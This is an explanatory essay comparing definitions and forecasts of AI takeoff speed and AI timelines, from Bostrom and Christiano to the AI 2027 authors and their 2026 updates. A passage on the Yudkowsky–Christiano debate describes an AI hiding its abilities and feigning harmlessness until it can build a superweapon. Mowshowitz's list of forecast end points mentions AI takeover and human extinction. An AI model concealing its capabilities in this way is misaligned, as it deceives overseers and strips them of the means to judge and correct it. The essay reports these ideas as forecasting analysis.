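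Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, which is the k = 1 case in the equation for Good's loop. The k = 2 case, in which intelligence reaches infinity in finite time, requires recalcitrance to halve every time intelligence doubles.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level. For instance, an AI that could read very quickly might absorb the internet in a short time, and a project that had used little hardware could buy much more. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found this argument weak because developers would probably have used the internet and cheap hardware already, on the way to human-level AI, and a project can make each of these gains only once. Someone else replied that an AI below the human level may not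 be able to read at all, so the first AI that could read would still have the whole internet to learn from. But this reply depends on a sudden jump in ability, which would itself need explaining.

### Christiano's doublings

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) measured takeoff by economic growth. He called it slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By the same reasoning, he expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now takes roughly 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would include several years of much faster growth, at about 19% a year.

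One reader of the essay pointed out that the two periods must not overlap. If output doubles during 2031, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending with 2031, so if the periods could overlap, every growing economy would meet the definition.

Christiano's main argument was that people usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still be very valuable, so companies would use it, and economic growth would rise before the most powerful systems existed. When Scott Alexander asked him, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

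Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement about fast takeoff is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He pictured AGI arriving in a world where everything was already going crazy. He thought his opponents pictured a world much like 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

A perfectly smooth takeoff can fail this test for "slow", though many people took the word to mean "smooth". *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, describes AI progress that accelerates gradually while AI is still a tiny part of the economy. By the time AI is large enough to show up in world output, it is growing too quickly for a four-year doubling to come first.

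A reply under the same post gave a numerical example of this. In the example, world output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from about 1% of human output to 100%, which almost doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the rest, so the takeoff just barely counts as slow.

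If AI output grows tenfold a year in the same model, the first one-year doubling begins when AIs produce only an eighth as much as people do. By then, leaving aside human growth, the economy has grown by about an eighth in four years. The takeoff therefore counts as fast, even though the growth curve has no jump. Christiano's test partly measures how steep growth is, and it can't be used to distinguish steep but continuous growth from a sudden jump.

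### Tasks and milestones

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) moved both the start and the end of takeoff earlier. It measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are enough chips to run a copy of the AI for every worker it would replace. Tasks count even if AI has not yet replaced the workers who do them.

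Davidson said the choice of 20% was fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because AI might reach it through a single success such as driving, and 50% too high because AI might already have transformed the world by then. He estimated that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. He also considered timing the rise in economic growth from 5% to 30% a year, which is easier to observe, but bottlenecks could hold growth down long after AI becomes capable.

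Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of the tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is the amount of computing in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Human investment alone would multiply effective compute by ten about every two years, so the increase would take eight years.

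A fuller economic model with more bottlenecks raised the estimate to about twelve years. Letting the AI help with the research lowered it to about five. Running the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs gave a median of about three years. Davidson's own median was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

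Davidson's median also depends on which tasks are counted. It rises from three years to five if the 20% and 100% refer only to research on software and hardware, because he thought research might be easier to automate than other work. AI would then pass the 20% mark in research well before it did so in the wider economy, so the measured period would start earlier.

Davidson separately guessed that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. His forecast was therefore a three-year takeoff by his own definition and a moderate one by Bostrom's. He chose to measure the period before AGI because he thought people disagreed more about how long AI would be hugely useful without yet matching humans.

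*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the time between four named milestones. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years, and assumes that scenario's date for the first milestone.

- A superhuman coder handles the coding in AI research. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy finishes tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.
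- A superhuman AI researcher is as good as the best human at all of AI research, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the median one. On a logarithmic scale, the gap is twice as wide.
- Artificial superintelligence has a similar margin over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

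If the best researcher in a company is four times as good as the median one, an AI researcher must be sixteen times as good as the best to count as superintelligent. The main difficulty in applying this definition is finding a unit for how good a researcher is.

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people would need to close it without AI help or more computing power. Their medians were about 4 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, 19 more to the superintelligent researcher and 95 more to superintelligence. Then they estimated how much AI would speed up the work, starting at 5 times with the superhuman coder and rising to 25, 250 and 2,000 times at the three later stages. If the speed-up rises steadily from 25 to 250 during the middle stretch, 19 years of human work take about three and a half months. Their median for the time from superhuman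 coder to superintelligence was about a year, with an 80% interval from about three months to more than seventy years.

They said that the forecast relied heavily on intuition. AI Futures (2025), a new model from the same group, instead started from an "automated coder", which can replace a project's whole coding staff but does not need to be 30 times as fast. Lifland gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of that point and 60% within three years. With his inputs, the model gave 26% and 43%. His own estimates were higher mainly because the model left out the automation of hardware research and production.

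Cotra wanted a measure that does not depend on agreeing what "superintelligence" is. In February 2026 she proposed using the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. One "year of progress" is the average amount made per calendar year over the past 20 years or so. She then asks how many years of progress the world would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028.

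In Cotra's version of a fast takeoff, AI improves itself through software alone for some months, while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting system then takes only days to months to invent things that would have taken people centuries. In a slow takeoff, the self-improvement loop has to include factories, chips and robots, so it builds up more gradually and the physical signs appear earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Her third possibility is no takeoff at all, in which AI speeds research up modestly or just keeps it from stagnating.

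### One future, five measures

Suppose AI equals people in January 2030 and becomes superintelligent in January 2031, while world output grows by 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 and then doubles in 2031. Three of the definitions need more details, so suppose also that AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2027, a superhuman coder arrives in January 2029, and physical technology makes ten years of progress in 2030 and thirty in 2031.

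| Definition | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | human-level AI, January 2030 | superintelligence, January 2031 | one year: moderate |
| Christiano | four-year doubling, 2027 to 2030 | one-year doubling, 2031 | slow |
| Davidson | 20% of tasks, January 2027 | 100% of tasks, January 2030 | three years, his median |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | superhuman coder, January 2029 | superintelligence, January 2031 | two years, twice their median |
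| Cotra | automated science, January 2030 | none; a rate per calendar year | ten, then thirty: closest to slow |

The people in the table define takeoff differently, and none of them is mistaken. Takeoff as Davidson defines it ends on the day that takeoff as Bostrom defines it begins. Someone who contrasts a few years with a decade, as Sam Altman of OpenAI has done with his "small number of years", would call this future a fast takeoff.

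The label "slow" in the second row depends on a small difference in growth. If output grows by 18% a year instead of 19%, it rises by 94% over the four years rather than doubling, and the same AI counts as a "fast" takeoff under Christiano's test. The choice of definition can also change one person's odds. Kokotajlo once put the chance of a hard takeoff at 70% on an intuitive reading of the words, and at about 85% under Christiano's definition. He has also argued against using world output at all, because people could lose control of AI before it has any large effect on the economy.

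### Why a slow takeoff can come sooner

Christiano wrote that a slower takeoff means faster progress. For example, two forecasters might both expect superintelligence in 2040. The one who expects a slow takeoff thinks AI will double the world economy between 2034 and 2038, while the other thinks 2038 will look fairly ordinary. The "slow" forecaster therefore expects powerful AI sooner. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about Davidson's report, shows this with two graphs. When they are overlaid, the line for a slow takeoff is higher at every point.

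There is also a causal reason. In a smooth takeoff, companies use each generation of AI to help build the next, whereas AI that suddenly becomes useful only near the end can't help much before then.

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's claim holds only if both forecasters expect superintelligence on the same date, and he saw no reason why they should. If a single discovery could make AI generally intelligent, that discovery might come early. The "slow" line could then start rising shortly before the "fast" line peaks, and reach the same height later. Yudkowsky is right that the claim depends on a shared end date. Measured from today, a slow takeoff could bring powerful AI either earlier or later than a fast one.

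### What each side expected to see

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online chat, and the two then argued about it directly. They agreed that AI would eventually change the world beyond recognition, but disagreed about the years just before that. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an earlier critique of Christiano's arguments, notes that even his gradual takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view.

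Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in many industries, with investment rising into the trillions of dollars. He expected that AI would at some point double the productivity of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He argued that if a system could foom in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and would have done it first.

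Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a nuclear pile and added numbers. If each fission causes 0.999 more on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows without limit, so a tiny difference in design can produce a huge difference in results. He thought the system that mattered might be an odd prototype, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, outside the areas that were getting most of the money. He expected world output to stay roughly on trend until AI killed everyone.

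He had two reasons to expect economic growth to stay smooth even if AI improved quickly. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology works, so useful AI might never show up in economic output. An AI might also hide what it can do. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon, so its best plan is to look harmless for the year it takes to get there.

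Yudkowsky and Christiano also returned to chimpanzees and humans, Yudkowsky's old example of a small change in brains with an enormous effect. Christiano answered that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees good at technology, so a simple change could greatly improve that ability. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, he argued, and would already have made such easy improvements. Yudkowsky replied that evolution hadn't selected humans for nuclear engineering either. The abilities that helped people chip hand axes turned out to be general enough for that too, and he thought AI might gain similarly general abilities by accident.

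In his reply, Christiano explains why the human jump need not happen again with AI, but he doesn't show that AI has no such threshold. His argument depends on developers being able to see which improvements are worth making.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky said that such growth would fit Christiano's view of the future much better than his own. But Yudkowsky could win a bet on it only if the world ended first.

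Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing system, would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then roughly double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. AI Futures put the income of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about fourfold annually. That figure covers far more than coding, but it suggests that Christiano was too cautious about the pace, though a steady fourfold trend is still the kind of curve he had in mind.

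Christiano and Yudkowsky did settle on one prediction, and Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Gold would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because he had given it twice the probability. Failure would earn Christiano only about an eighth of a bit. Christiano added that gold might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

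Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result showed little new ability, since the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder. Christiano had also warned that the bet had little to do with smooth progress in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated proofs. The result is therefore weak evidence about takeoff. It is some evidence that Yudkowsky was better at expecting surprises, though both men had thought gold was unlikely.

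### Arnold's complaint

In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, asked people to stop saying "slow takeoff" for something that might be quicker than a "fast" one. He had long assumed that the term meant a longer takeoff. Christiano expected both a smooth takeoff and a fairly distant date for powerful AI, which made the two ideas easy to confuse. Arnold thought that people on LessWrong had wasted a lot of time talking past each other as a result. He worried more that policymakers who were just starting to pay attention to AI would hear "slow", conclude that they had plenty of time, and choose their strategy accordingly.

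He did not give an example of a policymaker who had made this mistake. But well-informed readers of Christiano's essay had made it in 2018. One said "slow takeoff" usually came with a vague sense that existing institutions would cope. Another said it brought to mind human-level robots walking around for decades. Christiano had meant a few years of very rapid change.

Arnold preferred "smooth" and "sharp", but was also happy with the older "soft" and "hard". He thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" were accurate but had too many syllables to catch on.

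Some who replied thought he was naming the wrong property. One cared most about the time between the first AI that could transform the world and AI far more capable than people, and noted that this could be short even if progress was smooth. If the first takes 3 × 10^33 computing operations to train, the second takes 10^34, and training runs grow a little more than threefold each year, the two arrive about a year apart with no jump between them. If nobody can afford runs of that size until 2060, the takeoff is still smooth and short, but a long way off.

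That reader suggested "long duration" and "short duration". Arnold thought "long takeoff" would get mixed up with "long timelines", though he said the exchange had made him less confident. Someone else objected that "smooth" and "soft" also sound reassuring, and that most people would experience a smooth takeoff as abrupt. Arnold agreed, but did not want to fight over every connotation of a word. Another reply rejected all the pairs because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. It recommended naming a start and an end and giving the time between them.

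The last suggestion, to state a start and an end, seems the best of them, at least in writing. It would have exposed every difference in the table above. "Smooth" fixes the confusion that bothered Arnold, but a policymaker who hears it still doesn't know whether to plan for six months or ten years. People presumably keep using one word because a start and an end are a lot to fit into a conversation.

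### Agreement on dates

Cotra writes that a decade ago, people argued about whether AGI was more than a century away or might be only twenty years off. Now even many people who aren't worried about it expect it within ten years or even five, so she thinks similar timelines can obscure very different views of takeoff. Some see AGI as the next invention that keeps rich economies growing at 2% a year, or raises that rate by half a percentage point. Others expect that a few years after AGI arrives, the result will be something like contact with an unfathomably advanced alien species.

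Takeoff speed matters for policy because a country that reached AGI six months before its rivals could have weapons centuries ahead of theirs in a fast takeoff, but would have only an ordinary lead if technology advanced at its usual pace. Slowing AI down would also help more in a fast takeoff, since it would give people a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrived.

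Cotra has no survey to back this up. She also suggests that the word "AGI" is partly responsible. She writes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it. A weaker AGI arrives sooner and leaves more progress to be made before superintelligence, so someone who lowers the bar for AGI gets a shorter timeline and a slower takeoff without changing their forecast of what machines will be able to do in a given year.

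## What a timeline measures, and how its end point moved

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. Good and Vinge both made one before people used the word that way. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. His forecast had a milestone, a date and a probability, and many later forecasts lack at least one of these.

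Nobody seems to have dated the first use of the plural "AI timelines". "Timeline" had a technical sense by 2012, when Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They used "timeline predictions" for the dates by which forecasters expected AI to exist, and analysed 95 of them, going back to 1950. Both experts and non-experts most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. To make the forecasts comparable, Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, which discarded how sure each forecaster was. AI Impacts later reworked the collection and separated the years by which forecasters thought human-level AI was more likely than not from the years by which they thought it was less likely than not.

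In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, changed the milestone to "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term defines AI by its effects, so a system could qualify without matching people at everything. In a background post on advanced AI, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, notes in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that the post used 8,500 words to justify the claim.

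In 2020, Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to derive a probability distribution for when transformative AI would arrive. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. One of her lowest estimates was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10^24 operations. The highest was the computation all nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution, roughly 10^41. She then estimated when somebody could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her final distribution combined these results using weights, which mattered a great deal because the two estimates were 17 orders of magnitude apart.

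Cotra's median was about 2050. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that she would have given "meaningfully different numbers" if people had asked her on different days or framed the question differently.

### Milestone, distribution and condition

A complete timeline has a milestone, a probability for each possible date, and any condition that the forecast assumes. Most timelines in conversation lack at least one of these. For example, readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, discussed a forecast that gave a 25% chance by 2027 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The forecast has a milestone but gives a probability for only one date and states no condition. The milestone is also unclear. A reader who wanted to bet on a related forecast, about AI actually doing half of such jobs, first asked for a definition of "knowledge work" and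 wanted any new jobs that appear by 2030 to count.

People usually shorten a distribution to one year, and there are several ways to choose it. Here is an invented forecast for some milestone:

| Year | Chance it arrives that year | Chance it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4% | 4% |
| 2029 | 7% | 11% |
| 2030 | 9% | 20% |
| 2031 | 12% | 32% |
| 2032 | 7% | 39% |
| 2033 | 4% | 43% |
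| 2034 | 3% | 46% |
| 2035 | 3% | 49% |
| 2036 | 2% | 51% |
| Later or never | 49% | |

Suppose a forecaster's most likely single year, or mode, is 2031. Her median, the year when the cumulative chance passes 50%, is 2036. The chance passes 10% in 2029, which may be the date that matters to someone planning for a disaster. She could truthfully answer "when?" with any of the three years. If she said 2031 last spring and 2036 today, a newspaper might report a five-year delay even though her forecast hadn't changed.

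The mode is the easiest of the three to shift. The forecaster gives her most likely year, 2031, only a 12% chance. If she moved four percentage points from 2031 to 2030, the mode would come a year earlier, but the median and the 10% date would not change. Her forecast also has no average date, because she gives some probability to the milestone never arriving.

Conditions can change the answer just as much. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a milestone by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and 10% if governments do. If she thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, her overall figure is 45%. She could honestly report either 60% or 45%. If governments then slow AI down and the milestone hasn't been reached by the end of 2028, that doesn't show her 60% forecast was wrong, because its condition was never met.

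### The year in the title of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything during 2027. Many readers took the title as the date the authors expected this to happen.

Alexander had explained the choice of 2027 in *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten when the scenario came out. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

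A note added to the opening page of the AI 2027 scenario in November 2025 said that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Readers who had taken 2027 as the median had some excuse, because the text also described the course of events in 2027 as "roughly our median guess" and added that it could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. That seems to refer to how long the process takes once it has begun, rather than to its date.

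The confusion reached newspapers in January 2026, after the group released a new model with later dates for the automation of coding. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Lifland listed the errors in this and similar articles in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new figure of a different kind, and mistook a calculation based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's opinion. The group wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied that anything was wrong.

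The new figure was the model's result with every uncertain input set to its median, which can differ from the median of the model's results. Suppose a project has two stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so adding the medians gives two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year, and the median for the whole project is eleven years.

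Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. These were real delays of two to four years. Lifland conceded that comparing the medians was tricky for journalists, because the group hadn't reported its old ones very prominently.

### One forecaster, many milestones

Lifland also put together a history of his own and Kokotajlo's medians for AGI. The entries for Kokotajlo, with later ones added, show that the milestone moved along with the date:

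| Stated in | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | machines equal to people | about 2070 |
| Early 2020 | machines equal to people | about 2050 |
| November 2020 | the "point of no return" | 2030 |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of the jobs then fully remote | 2027 |
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| January 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 |
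| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |

The first two medians are Lifland's guesses based on what Kokotajlo had said about 2040. The largest remaining drop, from 2050 to 2030, comes where the milestone changes. People could lose the ability to influence events well before AI equals them at everything, so some of that twenty-year drop may reflect the new question rather than a new opinion. The fall from December 2030 to mid-2028 is also misleading, because for the automated coder alone, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a move from late 2029 to mid-2028, about a year and a half.

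Newer milestones cover less of what people do and are easier to check from inside a company. The group says an automated coder exists once the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the comments on the January clarification, a member of the group called this "a somewhat weaker milestone" than the superhuman coder of 2025. Switching to it should have made the forecast date earlier, but the new model's date was later, so the group had lengthened its forecast by more than the gap between the two dates.

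The test for a superhuman AI researcher also changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland had set requirements for skill, speed and numbers. By November 2026, the group was instead asking roughly whether a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. Taken literally, the new test is easier to pass, because a company might prefer AI alone to people alone while still getting much better results from both together.

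Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, predicted that a milestone it calls "powerful AI" would be reached by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defined the term so that the prediction could be tested, and put the chance of it coming true under that definition at about 6%. Its author gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had been more precise and had also predicted steps along the way.

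These milestones are not interchangeable. One commenter on the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* was close to Lifland on two of them, but expected the automated coder sooner than he did and AI that beats top experts at everything later. Which of the two has "shorter timelines" depends on the milestone. Cotra describes the same problem when she complains that people with the very shortest timelines often mean a mild kind of AGI.

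### How "long" became short

Toner's April 2025 essay was about how the words "long" and "short" had changed meaning while the milestone stayed roughly the same. She avoided "AGI" because experts use the term in such different ways. She preferred "human-level AI" and saw its vaguer sound as an advantage.

Toner describes the old debate as a perfectly sensible disagreement. One side said that an enormously consequential technology might arrive within a couple of decades and that people should prepare. The other said it wouldn't, so preparing would waste time. By 2025, industry leaders and traditional sceptics were both forecasting its arrival in three to twenty years, so even the sceptics' dates fell within the range that had once taken 8,500 words to defend.

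Forethought's *Broad Timelines* used Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as its example of someone with long timelines. His median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, then 20 years away. In 2016, Karnofsky had asked readers to accept only a 10% chance of reaching his milestone by 2036, also 20 years away. The milestones differ, but a forecaster in 2016 who gave a 50% chance of automating all remote work within 20 years would hardly have counted as having long timelines.

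Toner argues that a "long" timeline no longer justifies doing nothing. Whether she is right depends on how long preparation takes. If it takes fifteen years, a median of 2045 leaves little time to spare, but if it takes two, the old disagreement remains.

### November 2026

The dates moved earlier again during 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines.

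Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (presumably because 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). On this measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%.

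All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Such an AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how far it had automated its research tasks gave late 2027. Extending the trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to study and which experiments to run, in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Their own model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7, and a later date when they also required those runs to have a factor of just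 1.2 in May.

The methods' rough agreement doesn't count for much, because they overlap and most rely on figures from or about Anthropic. The authors wrote that they had hurried and might have made errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also couldn't confidently explain why their earlier model had been wrong. Their subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", again gave 2027 more weight than the percentages do.

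The forecast's condition matters because the forecasters want people to break it. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, a superhuman AI researcher would be unlikely in 2027, but that would not make the forecast wrong.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the update eight days later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He first asked "Time until what?" and listed six answers:

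- AI with particular capabilities exists.
- AI has some effect on the physical world.
- The point of no return passes, after which human decisions can't in practice change the outcome.
- AI has taken over AI research, with people effectively out of the loop.
- AI has visibly taken charge.
- Everyone is dead.

The superhuman researcher belongs to the first of these, since it describes what a company *could* do. The fourth requires the company to have done it, and managers might keep people involved for months or years out of caution. Mowshowitz's post also covers other people who had changed their forecasts. Even Christiano, who had made the case for a "slow" takeoff, now thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts have different end points, and Christiano's is about a risk, so nobody can rank the three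 by date alone.

### What the sceptics disputed

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but then had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that METR's evidence concerns AI doing AI research. TED-AI must also beat experts in every other field, and the data needed for that may be slow to collect. On this view, the superhuman researcher could arrive on schedule while TED-AI took many years more. (Tadepalli and Mowshowitz both call TED-AI a form of superintelligence. Lifland's group has used that word for something further off.)

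He also doubted the 1.7 figure. He thought Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which makes sense when researchers become more productive. According to a model he borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling the usual growth rate of this computing power would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported how much AI sped up their work, with answers as high as 12 times by October. Tadepalli calculated that even a factor of 7 would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI had asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best AI, which by his calculation implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models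 with GPT-5.2, an earlier model, rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 figure leaves out any speed-up that GPT-5.2 had already provided.

The writer Ramez Naam challenged a different part of the case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compared popular projections of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, projections from METR's benchmark were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The figures in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long for both. This is strong evidence against using benchmark tasks to predict when real jobs will be automated, but it matters less for the November update, which relied mainly on METR's estimate of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors had themselves written in August that the task-length method had "huge weaknesses".

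In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The first is a claim about timelines, and the second is about takeoff. Tadepalli partly accepted the timeline claim but saw no evidence for the takeoff claim.

The sceptics have the better argument on TED-AI, because the update offers little direct evidence that skill at AI research will carry over to everything else. The dispute over the superhuman researcher is closer. Todd (2026), who included his own forecasts, found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that forecasters have recently mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

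### A forecast becomes a camp

People also use "short timelines" and "long timelines" to say which side someone is on. *Updating my AI timelines* describes how its author offered to bet against people with short timelines, then found that others saw him as "a long AI timelines guy". He hadn't wanted that reputation, and he no longer held the view when he wrote about it. Tadepalli writes of "people who have long timelines" as a group with a typical argument. In 2021 Lifland discounted what he heard from people in AI safety because he thought the field attracts those who already have short timelines.

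A timeline can be hard to label as short or long even when the numbers are known. Suppose Ana gives a milestone a 30% chance by 2030 and has a median of 2050, while Ben gives the same milestone a 5% chance by 2030 and has a median of 2040. Ben has the shorter timeline by the usual measure, the median, but Ana has much more reason to worry about the next few years.

People in the camp now tend to agree on more than a date. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) says many people in AI safety have converged on a "superintelligence perspective": AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Only the first claim is a timeline in the original sense. The other two are about takeoff, and someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 can reject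 both.

"Short timelines" can also describe a plan. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, one reader argued that most people should "focus on short timelines", partly because AI arriving soon would be more dangerous and because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. The reader also thought an early arrival fairly likely, but the first two reasons don't depend on that, so Ana could follow this advice without moving her median from 2050.

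## Takeoff and timelines as questions on forecasting platforms and in surveys

Reducing Suffering's *Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software* (2014), by the writer Brian Tomasik, plots whether people expected a hard or soft takeoff against how long they had worked on commercial software. Those with more experience tended to expect a softer takeoff. Tomasik placed most of the people on the chart himself, based on what they had written, rather than by surveying them.

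Tomasik described "hard" as fast, with no time for response or competition, and the other end of the scale as more gradual, but gave no durations. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected AI to take a few years to go from slightly below human level to far above it, called that "semi-hard". Tomasik inferred Elon Musk's view of takeoff partly from his timeline. Musk had predicted human-level AI within a few years and was very worried about what would follow, so Tomasik assumed that he also expected a hard takeoff.

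In *Inverse relationship between belief in foom and years worked*, a discussion on LessWrong, readers objected that Tomasik's chart covered only sixteen people and that his choice of them could explain the pattern. One reader found birth years for nine of them and reported that the younger people expected harder takeoffs. Tomasik admitted that he had drawn the chart on a hunch.

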